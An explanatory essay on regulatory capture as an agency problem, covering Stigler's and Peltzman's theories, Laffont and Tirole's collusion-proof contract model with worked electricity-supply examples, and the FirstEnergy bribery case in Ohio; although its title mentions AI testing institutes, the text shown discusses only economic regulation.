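# Regulatory capture as an agency problem: how organized interest groups bend regulators, and what this predicts for government AI testing institutes

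## What is regulatory capture, and how did economists first explain it?

Regulatory capture occurs when a public agency is steered toward the interests of a group it affects and away from those of the public. Scholars have written about it since the 1950s, mostly with American examples, because agencies that Congress had set up to oversee railroads, truckers and airlines often seemed to protect them instead. A standard case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938 and which decided which airlines could fly which routes. Air travel grew into a mass business, but by 1971, when the University of Chicago economist George Stigler wrote about the board in *The theory of economic regulation*, it had still not allowed a single new trunk line, meaning a new carrier on the main long-distance routes. Four years later Donald Baker, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department,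 told a Senate subcommittee that regulatory agencies had generally used their broad discretion in favor of the companies they regulated.

### What counts as capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as an industry repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, through its own "intent and action". "Industry" is shorthand, since a labor union or an activist group can capture a regulator too. A rule that happens to enrich an industry does not qualify, because the rule may be a mistake, or the enrichment may be a by-product of serving the public well. This definition makes capture hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a demonstrated American case, but they concede that even there the airlines' part is hard to prove.

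An industry can try to influence the law itself or the way an agency applies it. If lobbyists persuade a legislature to write a favor into a statute, even an honest agency will deliver it by enforcing the law. If the statute is sound, the industry has to influence the officials who interpret and enforce it. The remedies differ, because replacing an agency's staff won't fix a flawed statute. The distinction also complicates defining the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That standard works well enough for identifying an agency that has departed from its statutes, but it can't detect an industry's influence on the statutes themselves.

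Capture can lead to more regulation or less. In the older examples, industries wanted rules because rules kept rivals out. More recent accusations, such as those that followed the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, are that agencies inspected too little or enforced too weakly. Carpenter and Moss call this second kind corrosive capture.

They also classify capture by how much harm it does. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with an entirely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without the rules. Suppose a safety inspectorate costs $20 million a year and prevents accidents worth $100 million. Industry pressure then weakens its inspections, and it prevents only $50 million. The public loses $50 million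 a year, but the inspectorate is still worth keeping because it prevents $30 million more in accidents than it costs. Later in the same volume, Moss and Carpenter say that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, and they suspect that strong capture is far less common.

### Why the smaller side can win

Passengers vastly outnumber airlines and can vote, so economists had to explain how the smaller side could win in a democracy. They took their explanation from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued that people do not work for a common interest merely because they share it. Each person weighs the effort and expense of taking part against their own share of the gain, and would rather let others do the work.

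Suppose an industry has five firms and 50 million customers. A proposed rule would keep out competitors and raise prices, costing each customer $2 a year, or $100 million in total. The firms would gain $90 million a year, or $18 million each. The other $10 million would be lost because customers would buy less at the higher price. Lobbying for the rule would cost $6 million. Any one firm could pay for the whole campaign, let the other four benefit for free, and still come out $12 million ahead in the first year.

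The customers could match that campaign for 12 cents apiece. But collecting 12 cents from each of 50 million people costs far more than the contributions are worth, and every customer knows that one missing contribution will not change the result. Most will never hear of the rule, because finding out about it takes more than $2 worth of anyone's time. Economists call this rational ignorance. So the rule passes, even though it destroys more value than it creates.

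### Stigler's market for regulation

In 1962, Stigler and Claire Friedland studied the regulation of electric utilities and found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Stigler at first believed that regulation was mostly ineffective, but he gradually abandoned that view as more studies came in. By 1971, he argued that regulation did have effects and that industries wanted them. He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", and that the industry is also its main beneficiary. He proposed treating regulation as a product that industries buy and political parties sell.

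The parties can sell an industry the use of the state's power to coerce. An industry can use that power to get cash, as the domestic airlines did when they collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, in some cases without carrying any mail. It can also ask the state to keep out new competitors, or to discourage substitutes for its product and encourage complements. Butter producers, in Stigler's example, want less margarine and more bread. Finally, it can ask the state to fix prices, which even a protected industry may need if it has many members who would otherwise undercut one another.

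Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would seek control over who could enter its market, usually in preference to cash. At the time, the United States limited oil imports. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although by his figures $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. The industry had reason to prefer quotas because a cash subsidy, unlike an import quota, attracts new refiners, who claim a share of it until little is left for the refiners who lobbied for it.

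In return, the industry gives politicians votes and resources such as campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Stigler conjectured that so many politicians are lawyers because companies can conveniently reward them by sending business to their law firms. A legislator who turns down requests from ten large industries gains ten well-funded opponents, and cannot count on voters to be grateful for protection they never knew about.

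Stigler did not think that an industry gets its favors in the form that would maximize profit, because the political process distorts them. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent.

Stigler's evidence came from state limits on the size and weight of trucks. By the early 1930s every state had such limits, and trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. Stigler reasoned that if organized interests shaped the limits, they would be stricter where rail hauls were short, because trucks hurt the railroads most there, and looser where farmers owned many trucks. He also expected states with better roads to allow heavier trucks. Data from 48 states fitted all three expectations. For every extra 100 miles in a state's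 average rail haul, the weight limit on four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher. Together the three factors accounted for half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected the railroads almost openly. They allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more and so competed with the train.

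It is unclear how much this proves, because the numbers may have an innocent explanation. Drawing on Carpenter's work, Carrigan and Coglianese suggest in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that states with long rail hauls may also be sparsely populated. A heavy truck endangers fewer people on an empty road, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set similar limits. The Texas and Louisiana rules are harder to explain this way, but those are only two of 48 states.

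In his other test, Stigler looked at when states began to license eleven occupations, including barbers, dentists and embalmers. Licensing keeps out newcomers, so he expected occupations to win it earlier in states where they were larger and more concentrated in cities. More than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he himself described the results as not robust.

### Peltzman's compromise price

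In Stigler's account, the industry usually wins, though other interests may reduce its gains. Sam Peltzman put the argument into mathematics in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), which changed its conclusion. In his model, the official wants political support from everyone who can give it, including consumers.

Write the official's support as M(p, π), where p is the price that the official sets and π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers resent it, and rises with profit, because firms reward the official who provides it. The two are linked. A higher price brings the industry more profit up to the monopoly price, beyond which lost sales outweigh the higher margin. The official therefore raises the price until one more small increase would lose as much support among consumers as it gains from the industry:

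a × π′(p) = b

Here a is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, π′(p) is the extra profit from raising the price by a dollar, and b is the support lost from that increase. Since a and b are both positive, π′(p) must be positive too. At the monopoly price π′(p) is zero, so the official must set a lower price.

For example, suppose customers buy 100 − p units of a good at price p, and each unit costs $20 to make. Competition would hold the price at $20 and leave no profit, while a monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. If the official lowers the price from $60 to $59, the industry loses $1 of profit and customers save about $40. Any official who needs some consumer support would make that cut. Raising the price from $20 to $21 gives the industry $79 and takes roughly the same amount from customers. The official will do this only if giving the industry a dollar gains more support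 than taking a dollar from customers loses, and Olson's logic suggests that it often will.

Suppose each dollar of profit gains the official one unit of support and each dollar added to the price loses 40 units. The official sets the price at $40, and the industry earns $1,200. If consumers become better organized, so that each dollar added to the price loses 60 units, the price drops to $30 and profit to $700. In both cases, the industry benefits from regulation but doesn't get everything it wants. Gary Becker later recast regulation as a contest between pressure groups.

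### How the theory has aged

Events soon counted against the strong version of Stigler's claim. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the federal government dismantled much of the regulation that the airline, trucking and telephone industries were supposed to prize. It had also imposed environmental and safety rules that industries had fought. Peltzman later concluded, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that capture theory fits trucking and occupational licensing but quickly had problems elsewhere, most prominently with environmental regulation.

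Peltzman had seen one of these reversals firsthand, and he describes it in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection of reassessments by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. In 1970 and 1971 he worked on a plan to let railroads and truckers compete more freely, as a staff member of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers. The truckers and their union, the Teamsters, lobbied hard against it. The railroads and the companies that shipped freight stood to gain but did little to support it. Then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives summoned everyone involved, explained that most congressional districts contained a few truckers and a Teamsters local, and had the plan killed.

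That leader, Gerald Ford, revived the same plan as president in 1975, and within five years every item on the 1971 agenda was law. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation, which had made falling prices valuable to politicians, and to the failing railroads, which had begun to cost Congress billions. Olson's logic explains the plan's defeat in 1971 better than its later success, and Peltzman admits that economists still lack a good theory of how regulation begins and ends.

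He thinks the theory is much better at explaining what happens in between. An industry often resists the creation of an agency. Once the agency exists, the industry is sure to be heard, while other interests have to organize and apply their own pressure to get a hearing. This claim is much more modest than Stigler's in 1971, and it has held up better.

In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner considered the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available, though with significant weaknesses. According to Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Posner wondered forty years later whether to retire the term. The agencies that inspired it ran something like cartels for single industries, whereas newer ones such as the Environmental Protection Agency oversee a subject rather than an industry, and people argue mostly about how strict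 they should be.

### The missing agency

The early models contain no real agency, which is awkward if the theory is strongest at explaining what happens after an agency exists. In Stigler's model, the political party sells regulation, and Carrigan and Coglianese criticize him for making little effort to distinguish legislators from the officials who work under them. In Peltzman's model, a single official sets the price directly.

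These models also leave out officials' ignorance of the industry's costs. Voters may not follow politics, but the official in the example above knows that a unit costs $20 to make, and so knows how much profit each price will yield. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, therefore describe the work of Peltzman and Becker as complete-information models. Real legislators do not know a company's costs. They set up agencies largely to find out, and an agency that knows more than the legislators can mislead them.

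Jean Tirole had worked out the basic idea in 1986, in a model of organizations with three tiers. An employer hires a supervisor to watch a worker because the supervisor sees things the employer cannot. But because the employer cannot see them, the supervisor and the worker can strike a deal in which the supervisor is rewarded for a report that suits the worker. Laffont and Tirole then applied this structure to regulation. The principal, at the top, is the legislature or government that makes the decisions. The agency is in the middle and gathers information, and the firm is at the bottom.

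The firm has an interest in what the agency reports because of what economists call informational rent. Suppose a government needs a company to supply a region with electricity but does not know whether the company's costs are $100 million or $120 million a year. It must secure the supply, so it pays $120 million. If the true cost is $100 million, the company keeps the other $20 million as informational rent for as long as the government does not know. Similarly, a company that knows its plant is unsafe saves the cost of repairs for as long as the government believes the plant is safe. An agency that discovers and reports the truth ends the rent, so the electricity company could spend up to $20 million a year to keep the agency silent.

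The ways a dishonest agency can mislead others depend on the kind of information it holds. Hard information is evidence the agency can prove to others, such as audited accounts or a photograph of a cracked pipe. The agency can hide this evidence but cannot fabricate it. Soft information, such as an inspector's impression that a plant's managers cut corners, cannot be proved, so the agency can distort or invent it. Laffont and Tirole assumed that the agency's information about costs was hard. In their model, an agency that wants to protect the firm can therefore lie only by reporting that it looked and found nothing.

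## How does an agency come to hide what it knows?

An agency that finds something and reports nothing gives up the credit for its discovery, so it needs a reason to keep quiet. In a model they circulated in 1988 and published in 1991, Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm provides this reason by making silence worth more to the agency than reporting. They work out how much the firm would pay for silence, how much the legislature must pay to outbid it, and how the legislature changes the firm's contract so that there is less to hide. Dal Bó's review of the field, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), explains influence over regulators with a model of the same kind.

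Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, had already shown how much a secret deal between a supervisor and a worker can harm an employer. In his example, an engineer samples the parts a worker makes and reports how many are faulty. An engineer on a flat salary has no reason to lie, so the employer can use the reports to set the worker's pay. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the employer learns nothing from the reports and might as well not employ an engineer.

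### What a firm can offer

Laffont and Tirole name five ways an industry can reward its regulators. It can bribe them, which they consider feasible but uncommon. It can offer the prospect of a job with a regulated company or its law firm. Personal relationships can make officials reluctant to be hard on people they know. The industry can also refrain from criticizing an agency's management in public. Finally, it can win over elected politicians who have influence over the agency, using campaign contributions or the votes and lobbying of its employees, shareholders, suppliers and the towns where it has plants.

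Cash is the least convenient of these because it leaves evidence. Anyone who discovers that a contractor paid an official can use the payment as proof of a deal, whereas a contractor that hires the official two years later can say it wanted a talented employee. Tirole therefore expects most hidden rewards to take forms other than money. He mentions defense contractors who accept the blame for failures by government staff, and workers who make a foreman's life easier by not going on strike. Economists often call all such favors bribes for short, and *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of his Nobel Prize-winning work in economics, does the same.

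Sometimes a company also pays the regulator. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, has acknowledged that executives it later fired paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo just before he became chair of the state's utilities commission in 2019. ABC 17 News' *Texts detail how Ohio regulator gave FirstEnergy inside help* describes March 2020 messages in which the company's chief executive and a senior vice president wrote that Randazzo had overruled commission members and staff and had suppressed an audit report that might have hurt FirstEnergy. If they were right, he withheld hard evidence, as the agency does in Laffont and Tirole's model.

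Randazzo resigned in November 2020, after FBI agents searched his home. According to The Vindicator's *FirstEnergy to pay $230M fine* (2021), FirstEnergy described the money as a payment to end a consulting agreement, and Randazzo said that he had carried out his duties "conscientiously, lawfully" and with a balance of interests in mind. The first prosecution of two former FirstEnergy executives ended in a mistrial in early 2026, and prosecutors had indicted them again by June, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026).

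### Who knows what

In the model, a firm produces a quantity q at a total cost of

C = (β − e) × q

Here β is the cost of each unit before the managers do anything to reduce it, and e is the amount their effort takes off. The firm's technology determines β, which is low with probability ν and high otherwise, and Δβ is the gap between the two values. The firm knows its own β, but the legislature knows only the two possible values and their probabilities. The legislature can see the total cost afterward but can't tell whether a low cost comes from good technology or the managers' effort.

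Effort is a burden to the managers, and ψ(e) is the monetary value of that burden at effort level e. It rises faster as effort increases, because each further saving is harder to find. The legislature reimburses the firm's costs and pays it an additional fee, t. The firm's rent is the fee minus the burden of effort, t − ψ(e), and the firm will refuse the contract if this is negative.

The legislature raises the money through taxes, which cause some harm themselves, for example by discouraging work. Each dollar it raises therefore costs the public 1 + λ dollars. Laffont and Tirole put λ at roughly 0.3 for the United States. Because of this cost, the legislature dislikes leaving rents to the firm, even though it counts the firm's profit as part of social welfare.

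The agency investigates the firm. With probability p it finds proof of β, and otherwise it learns nothing. The legislature then offers contracts to the agency and the firm. Those two may then make a side contract, a hidden deal in which the firm rewards the agency for a favorable report. Next, the agency reports, the firm chooses its effort, and then everyone collects their money.

Suppose, for example, that a firm must supply 10 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, so q = 10 with costs counted in millions of dollars. Before any effort, the cost is equally likely to be $20 or $24 per megawatt-hour, so Δβ = 4 and ν = 1/2. Let ψ(e) = e²/2, also in millions, and λ = 0.25.

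### What the firm stands to lose

If the legislature knew β, it would ask for an effort of 10. Taking another dollar off the cost of each megawatt-hour saves $10 million, but at that level it also adds $10 million to the managers' burden, so more effort would bring no gain. A high-cost firm would produce for $140 million and a low-cost firm for $100 million. Each would receive a fee of $50 million, which would exactly compensate its managers for their effort, so neither firm would earn any rent.

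Now suppose nobody can tell the legislature which kind of firm it is dealing with. The legislature still needs the electricity, so it must offer terms that a high-cost firm will accept, which are to produce for $140 million and collect a fee of $50 million. A low-cost firm could take the same terms. It would need an effort of only 6 to get its cost down to $14 per megawatt-hour. The firm values that effort at $18 million, so it would keep the other $32 million of the fee.

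The legislature can offer a separate contract for producing at $100 million, but a low-cost firm will choose it only if it yields the same $32 million profit, which requires a fee of $82 million. The legislature then pays $182 million in all instead of $190 million, but the firm still earns $32 million because the legislature doesn't know that its costs are low.

In general, the low-cost firm's rent is the burden it escapes by posing as a high-cost firm:

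Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

Here e is the effort that the legislature asks of a *high-cost* firm. With the numbers above, Φ(e) = e²/2 − (e − 4)²/2 = 4e − 8, which gives $32 million when e is 10. The rent grows with e because each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, so avoiding the last four dollars of cost reduction is worth more when the target is higher.

The legislature can therefore reduce a low-cost firm's rent by requiring less effort from a high-cost one. Lowering e from 10 to 9.2 raises the high-cost firm's production cost to $148 million and reduces its fee to about $42.3 million. Production and effort together then cost about $190.3 million instead of $190 million, but the low-cost firm's rent falls by $3.2 million, to $28.8 million.

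The legislature stops at 9.2 because each further cut in e wastes more than the last. Each dollar it takes off e saves $4 million of rent, and saving that much in taxes is worth $1 million to society. Taking off another dollar also wastes $(10 − e) million, which is paid from taxes and so costs society $1.25 × (10 − e) million. The two kinds of firm are equally likely, so the gain and the loss balance when 1.25 × (10 − e) = 1, or e = 9.2. The legislature asks for this level whenever an honest agency has found nothing, just as it would if it had no agency.

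The example also shows why the firm gains only from hiding proof that its costs are low. If the agency can prove that costs are high, the legislature asks for an effort of 10 and pays $50 million. Without that proof, it asks for 9.2 and pays $42.3 million. The fee just covers the managers' burden in both cases, so the firm gains nothing from the agency's silence. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences puts it, a manager does not mind revealing that the job is difficult. But if the agency can prove that costs are low, the firm's stake in its silence is the $28.8 million rent that a report would wipe out.

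### Outbidding the firm

A low-cost firm would pay at most its whole rent to keep the agency quiet. A favor worth $1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ_f dollars, where λ_f is the transfer cost. For example, an official may value a $200 dinner at only $100. Cash bribes expose both sides to prosecution, and an official who cares about public service will want compensation for neglecting it. Laffont and Tirole also count the cost of organizing as part of λ_f, but this cost is small for a single firm.

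Let s* be the agency's ordinary pay and s1 its pay when it proves that costs are low. An agency that hides its proof loses s1 − s*, so the firm has to make up at least that much. The firm will not find the deal worthwhile if

(1 + λ_f)(s1 − s*) ≥ Φ(e)

Economists call rules that meet this condition collusion-proof. The legislature funds the reward from taxes, so it offers the smallest one that works, s1 = s* + Φ(e)/(1 + λ_f). It adds nothing to the agency's pay for any other report, because the firm would not pay to suppress proof of high costs, and an agency that has learned nothing has no evidence to suppress.

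If λ_f = 1, the firm must spend $2 to give the agency $1 of benefit. With a rent of $28.8 million at stake, the legislature would have to offer the agency $14.4 million for its proof.

It can pay less than that by shrinking the rent. When the agency is honest, asking less of a high-cost firm saves money only if the agency has found nothing and the firm's costs are low. When the agency might collude, the same step also saves money if the agency has found proof, because the reward is tied to the rent. The legislature therefore goes further than before, until

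(1 + λ)(1 − ν)(1 − p)(q − ψ′(e)) = λν[(1 − p) + p/(1 + λ_f)]Φ′(e)

The left side is the waste from lowering e a little more, which arises only when costs are high and the agency has found nothing. The right side is the tax damage avoided by paying a smaller rent and a smaller reward.

Suppose the agency finds proof half the time (p = 1/2). The four combinations of high or low costs and proof or no proof are then equally likely, so the odds cancel out. Taking a dollar off e saves $4 million of rent and $2 million of reward, and avoiding that $6 million in taxes is worth $1.5 million. Setting 1.25 × (10 − e) equal to 1.5 gives e = 8.8. The rent is then $27.2 million, and the agency's reward is half of that, $13.6 million. If the firm could pass on favors without loss (λ_f = 0), e would be 8.4, and the rent and the reward would each be $25.6 million.

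| Situation | Effort asked of a high-cost firm without proof | Its production cost | Rent of a low-cost firm without proof | Agency's reward for proving low costs | Society's expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agency, legislature ignores rents | 10 | $140m | $32.0m | none | $2.0m |
| Honest agency | 9.2 | $148m | $28.8m | none | $1.9m |
| Agency might collude, λ_f = 1 | 8.8 | $152m | $27.2m | $13.6m | $2.8m |
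| Agency might collude, λ_f = 0 | 8.4 | $156m | $25.6m | $25.6m | $3.6m |

The last column shows how much society loses in each case compared with having a legislature that knows everything. The loss includes wasted effort and the damage done by taxes, but not the rents and rewards themselves, which only move money from taxpayers to someone else. Without any agency, the loss would be $3.8 million a year. An honest agency halves it, so it is worth employing as long as it costs society less than $1.9 million a year. An agency that the firm can reward without any loss is worth only $0.2 million, which makes it almost as useless as Tirole's engineer.

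A high-cost firm with an easier target keeps less of any money it saves, an arrangement economists call low-powered incentives. Tirole's Nobel lecture, *Market Failures and Public Policy* (2014), justifies this arrangement on the grounds that high rents increase what a firm gains by capturing its regulator. The example holds output fixed, but in the full model customers suffer too. A firm that works less hard to cut costs has a higher cost per unit, so the legislature sets a higher price and customers buy less.

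The firm is also worse off when it has the power to reward the agency. It gains nothing from that power, since the legislature always outbids it, and it earns less rent when the agency really has found nothing. The rent is $28.8 million with an honest agency and $27.2 million with one the firm could tempt. The firm would do better if it could convince the legislature that it couldn't do officials any favors.

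A more capable agency can make the legislature more suspicious of firms that claim high costs. If the agency finds proof 80 percent of the time instead of 50, with λ_f still at 1, the effort asked of a high-cost firm when no proof is found drops from 8.8 to 7.6. The legislature expects to pay the agency's reward more often, so it wants the reward to be smaller. The waste from asking for less effort also occurs rarely, because the agency rarely fails to find proof.

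### Why nobody pays a bribe

In the model's solution, the agency always reports truthfully and the firm never pays it anything. Laffont and Tirole prove that the legislature loses nothing by considering only rules that lead to this outcome, and the example shows why.

Suppose the legislature kept the agency's pay flat, and the agency agreed to hide its proof in return for favors worth $10 million. With λ_f = 1, these favors would cost the firm $20 million, leaving it with $8.8 million of its $28.8 million rent. The legislature could instead have promised $10 million to the agency and $8.8 million to the firm if the agency reported honestly. Both would be as well off as under their deal, and the treasury would save the $10 million lost in passing on the favors. The legislature would save even more by paying the agency $14.4 million and the firm nothing. Even if favors involved no waste, the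 legislature would be no worse off paying the agency directly.

An investigator would find no bribes or missing files at this agency. But because a bribe was possible, the agency receives a bonus, the firm gets an easier target and, in the full model, prices are higher. Laffont and Tirole therefore expect actual attempts at capture to be only the "tip of the iceberg". The larger part is the rules that exist to prevent capture. Tirole makes a similar point about workplaces. Employers rarely ask a foreman how hard each worker is trying because they do not expect an honest answer, so the foreman has few opportunities to lie.

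This makes the theory difficult to test. A count of scandals will underestimate the problem. Researchers could count easy cost targets instead, but that may overestimate it. In the example, the possibility of collusion explains only a third of the gap between 10 and 8.8. The legislature would have created the rest anyway, to reduce the firm's rent. Easy targets can also have reasons unrelated to rents or capture. As Tirole notes, a firm that keeps whatever it saves may save money by lowering quality.

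The agency's reward is the least realistic part of the solution, since inspectors seldom receive millions of dollars for an unwelcome finding. A legislature can favor helpful agencies in other ways. Laffont and Tirole point out that Congress can cut an agency's budget, narrow its jurisdiction, hold embarrassing investigations or abolish it. But if the agency is treated the same whatever it reports, then s1 = s*, and the no-collusion condition fails whenever there is any rent to protect. Nothing then stops the agency from hiding its proof except the difficulty of rewarding it for doing so. The model has no bribes only because its legislature rewards honesty, so it gives no reason to expect honest agencies where legislatures do not.

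### What the model takes for granted

Laffont and Tirole assume that the legislature wants what is best for society. They call this assumption "clearly an oversimplification" and defend it mainly as a first step. They also suggest that the model's "agency" could stand for a regulator together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" for everyone else.

That reading does not fit the rest of the Ohio case. In the *FirstEnergy deferred prosecution agreement* (2021), the company admitted paying a group controlled by the Speaker of the Ohio House to influence and reward him. Between April and October 2019, the group received more than $13 million from FirstEnergy and more than $40 million from a subsidiary. In return, the Speaker was to help pass a law that subsidized the subsidiary's nuclear plants and to defeat a referendum against it. He helped draft the bill and pressed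 other officials to support it. When a firm can buy the people who write the rules, it has less need to buy the agency's silence, and the model predicts little about what those rules will be.

Another assumption is that the firm and the agency can rely on each other's promises. No court will enforce a bribe, so Tirole looks to repeated dealings. A regulator and a firm that expect to work together for years can each punish the other for a broken promise. When people deal with each other only briefly, a sense of honor or social custom may also lead them to keep their promises, though probably less reliably. Prosecutors said FirstEnergy paid Randazzo to further its interests as the state's top utility regulator. If so, the company paid first and had to trust him to deliver, whereas in the model the exchange of payment for silence binds both sides. When this trust is weak, the firm has to offer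 more to get the same result, much as if its transfer cost were higher.

The firm must also know what the agency has found, since otherwise it might pay for silence when the agency has found nothing. Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm knows, and they note that the agency could show the firm its evidence.

The solution depends heavily on that evidence being hard. If the agency had only an impression that costs were low, a $13.6 million reward for reporting low costs would tempt it to report them regardless of the truth. The legislature would then have to worry about false reports as well as concealment. Laffont and Tirole find that in a variant of the model with soft information and more than one organized group, the legislature may even do better by allowing some bribes.

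The legislature must also be unable to replace the firm or do without it. If the legislature could refuse to deal with high-cost firms, a low-cost firm would gain nothing by pretending to have high costs. In the simple version with two types of firm, the low-cost firm would then earn no rent and have no reason to reward the agency. But refusing would mean going without electricity whenever costs turned out to be high, which in the example would be half the time.

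Finally, Laffont and Tirole treat the chance of finding proof, p, as fixed by the agency's budget, so the agency decides what to report but not how hard to look. A firm might prefer to pay the agency to search less, because an agency that has never found the evidence has nothing to hide or leak. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's original model by letting the worker pay the supervisor to stop monitoring. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the employer can ignore this kind of collusion if monitoring is likely to turn up information at low cost. In other cases it may matter a great deal, since a legislature that receives a report of "nothing found" cannot tell whether the agency searched hard and found nothing, hid what it found or never looked.

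## Why might weaker incentives and less discretion protect against capture?

A legislature that cannot trust a report of "nothing found" can protect itself by making less depend on the report. Laffont and Tirole's other remedy, a large reward for each discovery, is hard for governments to offer. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, attributes this to the goals that governments set. A company can tie its managers' pay to profit, but Congress instructs the Environmental Protection Agency to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, and a bonus formula would have to state in advance how much cost is reasonable. Officials would also focus on whatever the formula measured. For example, a tax collector paid a share of the taxes would have little reason to treat taxpayers decently.

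Tirole therefore expects officials' pay to vary little with results, and he sees rigid rules as a substitute. He thinks bureaucrats go by the rule book because nobody trusts them to use information that affects other people.

### Price caps and cost reimbursement

Under a price cap, the regulator fixes a price in advance and the firm keeps whatever it saves. Under cost reimbursement, the firm gets back whatever it spends. The electricity company in the earlier example has a very different stake in the agency's report under each scheme.

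Suppose the government offers a fixed sum for the year's electricity and does not look at the firm's costs. To guarantee supply, it must offer $190 million, which just covers production and the managers' effort in a high-cost firm. A low-cost firm needs only $150 million, so it keeps $40 million. If the agency proves that costs are low, the government can cut the price to $150 million. A low-cost firm therefore gains $40 million a year if the agency stays silent.

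When the government reimburses all of a firm's costs, the firm earns no rent whether those costs are high or low, so it has no stake in what the agency reports. But its managers also gain nothing by cutting costs, so they make no effort to do so. The government then pays a high-cost firm $240 million and a low-cost firm $200 million, in each case $50 million more than production and effort need to cost.

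Full reimbursement is an expensive way to protect against capture. Even if the agency hid everything it found, the price cap would cost society only $5 million a year on average, through the damage done by the taxes that pay for the rent. Reimbursement would cost $62.5 million. It would be better only if the managers' efforts could save less than $4 million a year, after allowing for the burden on them. Laffont and Tirole therefore predict contracts only "somewhat closer to cost-plus" than they would expect with an honest agency. Full reimbursement makes sense mainly where managers have little control over costs.

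Reimbursing a firm's costs in full also gives it a reason to corrupt government auditors. If the firm gets back every dollar it can show on an invoice, an auditor who approves a false invoice for $1 million is worth $1 million to the firm. Tirole concedes in a footnote that contracts of this kind may be especially prone to such corruption.

### Why a cruder rule can do better

Laffont and Tirole measure an agency's discretion by how much regulatory decisions change with its reports. Reducing discretion wastes information. They use the example of a utility with two groups of customers to show when that waste is worth accepting. One group is cheaper to serve, but the legislature doesn't know which. If each group pays a price based on its own cost, the expensive group has a reason to reward the firm, or an agency that reports on the firm, for falsely reporting that the group is the cheap one.

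Suppose the groups are two towns. Each buys 100 − p units at price p, and a unit costs $20 to supply in one town and $22 in the other. If each town pays its own cost, being named as the cheap town rather than the expensive one is worth $158 to a town's residents. If both towns pay $21, the firm still breaks even and nobody gains from a lie about which town is cheaper. The cheap town then buys slightly too little and the expensive town slightly too much, but the total loss to society is only $1.

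Now suppose the costs are $20 and $40. Being named the cheap town is worth $1,400, about nine times as much as before. A single price of $30 costs society $100, a hundred times as much as before. As the difference in cost grows, the loss from treating different cases alike rises much faster than the temptation to lie about them. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature therefore imposes a uniform price when the difference is small and allows separate prices when it is large.

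Procurement rules follow similar reasoning. An official who can weigh a bidder's reliability and reputation can also favor a friend. Tirole suggests that this is why governments often prioritize price over quality, or require a detailed written justification for choosing a more expensive bid. A fixed rule about who may enter a market can likewise be safer than case-by-case decisions if a government might protect an established company from rivals, or let in too many of them as a favor.

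A simple mandate can also help by making an official's performance easier to judge. Tirole, citing the political scientist James Q. Wilson, gives the example of the US Social Security Administration, whose task is to pay benefits on time and accurately. Officials who care about their careers will work at what others can see and judge, but neglect the rest. Wilson observed that diplomats take little interest in embassy security, and intelligence officers too little in counterintelligence.

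Governments can also limit how long an official's decision lasts. A long contract at a fixed price gives a firm a reason to invest in cheaper production. With short contracts, the firm expects the next government to cut the price once the investment has lowered its costs, so it may not invest. But a captured government can use a long contract to keep an inflated price in place after it leaves office. With a short contract, the next government can end the arrangement.

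### A mandate that gives customers a reason to check

Some governments forbid regulators from subsidizing the utilities they oversee. The utility must then recover all its costs from its customers. Economists usually consider this wasteful because much of the cost of a service like a telephone network is fixed. Adding that cost to the price of each call discourages calls that would have cost almost nothing to connect. In a companion paper to their model of capture, Laffont and Tirole ask whether distrust of regulators could justify the ban.

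They compare two mandates. Under one, the agency sets the price close to the cost of an extra unit, and taxpayers cover the fixed cost. Under the other, there is no subsidy and the price covers the average cost. Under both mandates, the agency knows whether the fixed cost is high or low, and the firm may reward it for claiming a low cost is high. This time its information is soft, so it can lie outright. It must announce its decision at a hearing before the decision takes effect, and customers can pay for an investigation. If they find proof of a lie, a court corrects the decision and the agency loses its pay.

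With a subsidy, an agency's lie about the fixed cost does not change the price, so customers have no reason to investigate. The taxpayers who bear the loss are too scattered to investigate either, so the agency lies whenever the fixed cost is low. Without a subsidy, the lie raises the price, and customers can gain by exposing it.

Suppose an investigation costs customers $1 million and exposing a lie saves them $10 million. They will investigate only if at least one in ten of the agency's claims of high cost is false. Suppose the agency gets favors worth $12 million from the firm if its lie goes undetected, but loses $4 million in pay if customers catch it. It will lie unless customers investigate at least three-quarters of its claims. The two sides settle at these rates, so the ban makes lies less common but doesn't eliminate them. If investigations were cheaper, customers would tolerate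 fewer lies.

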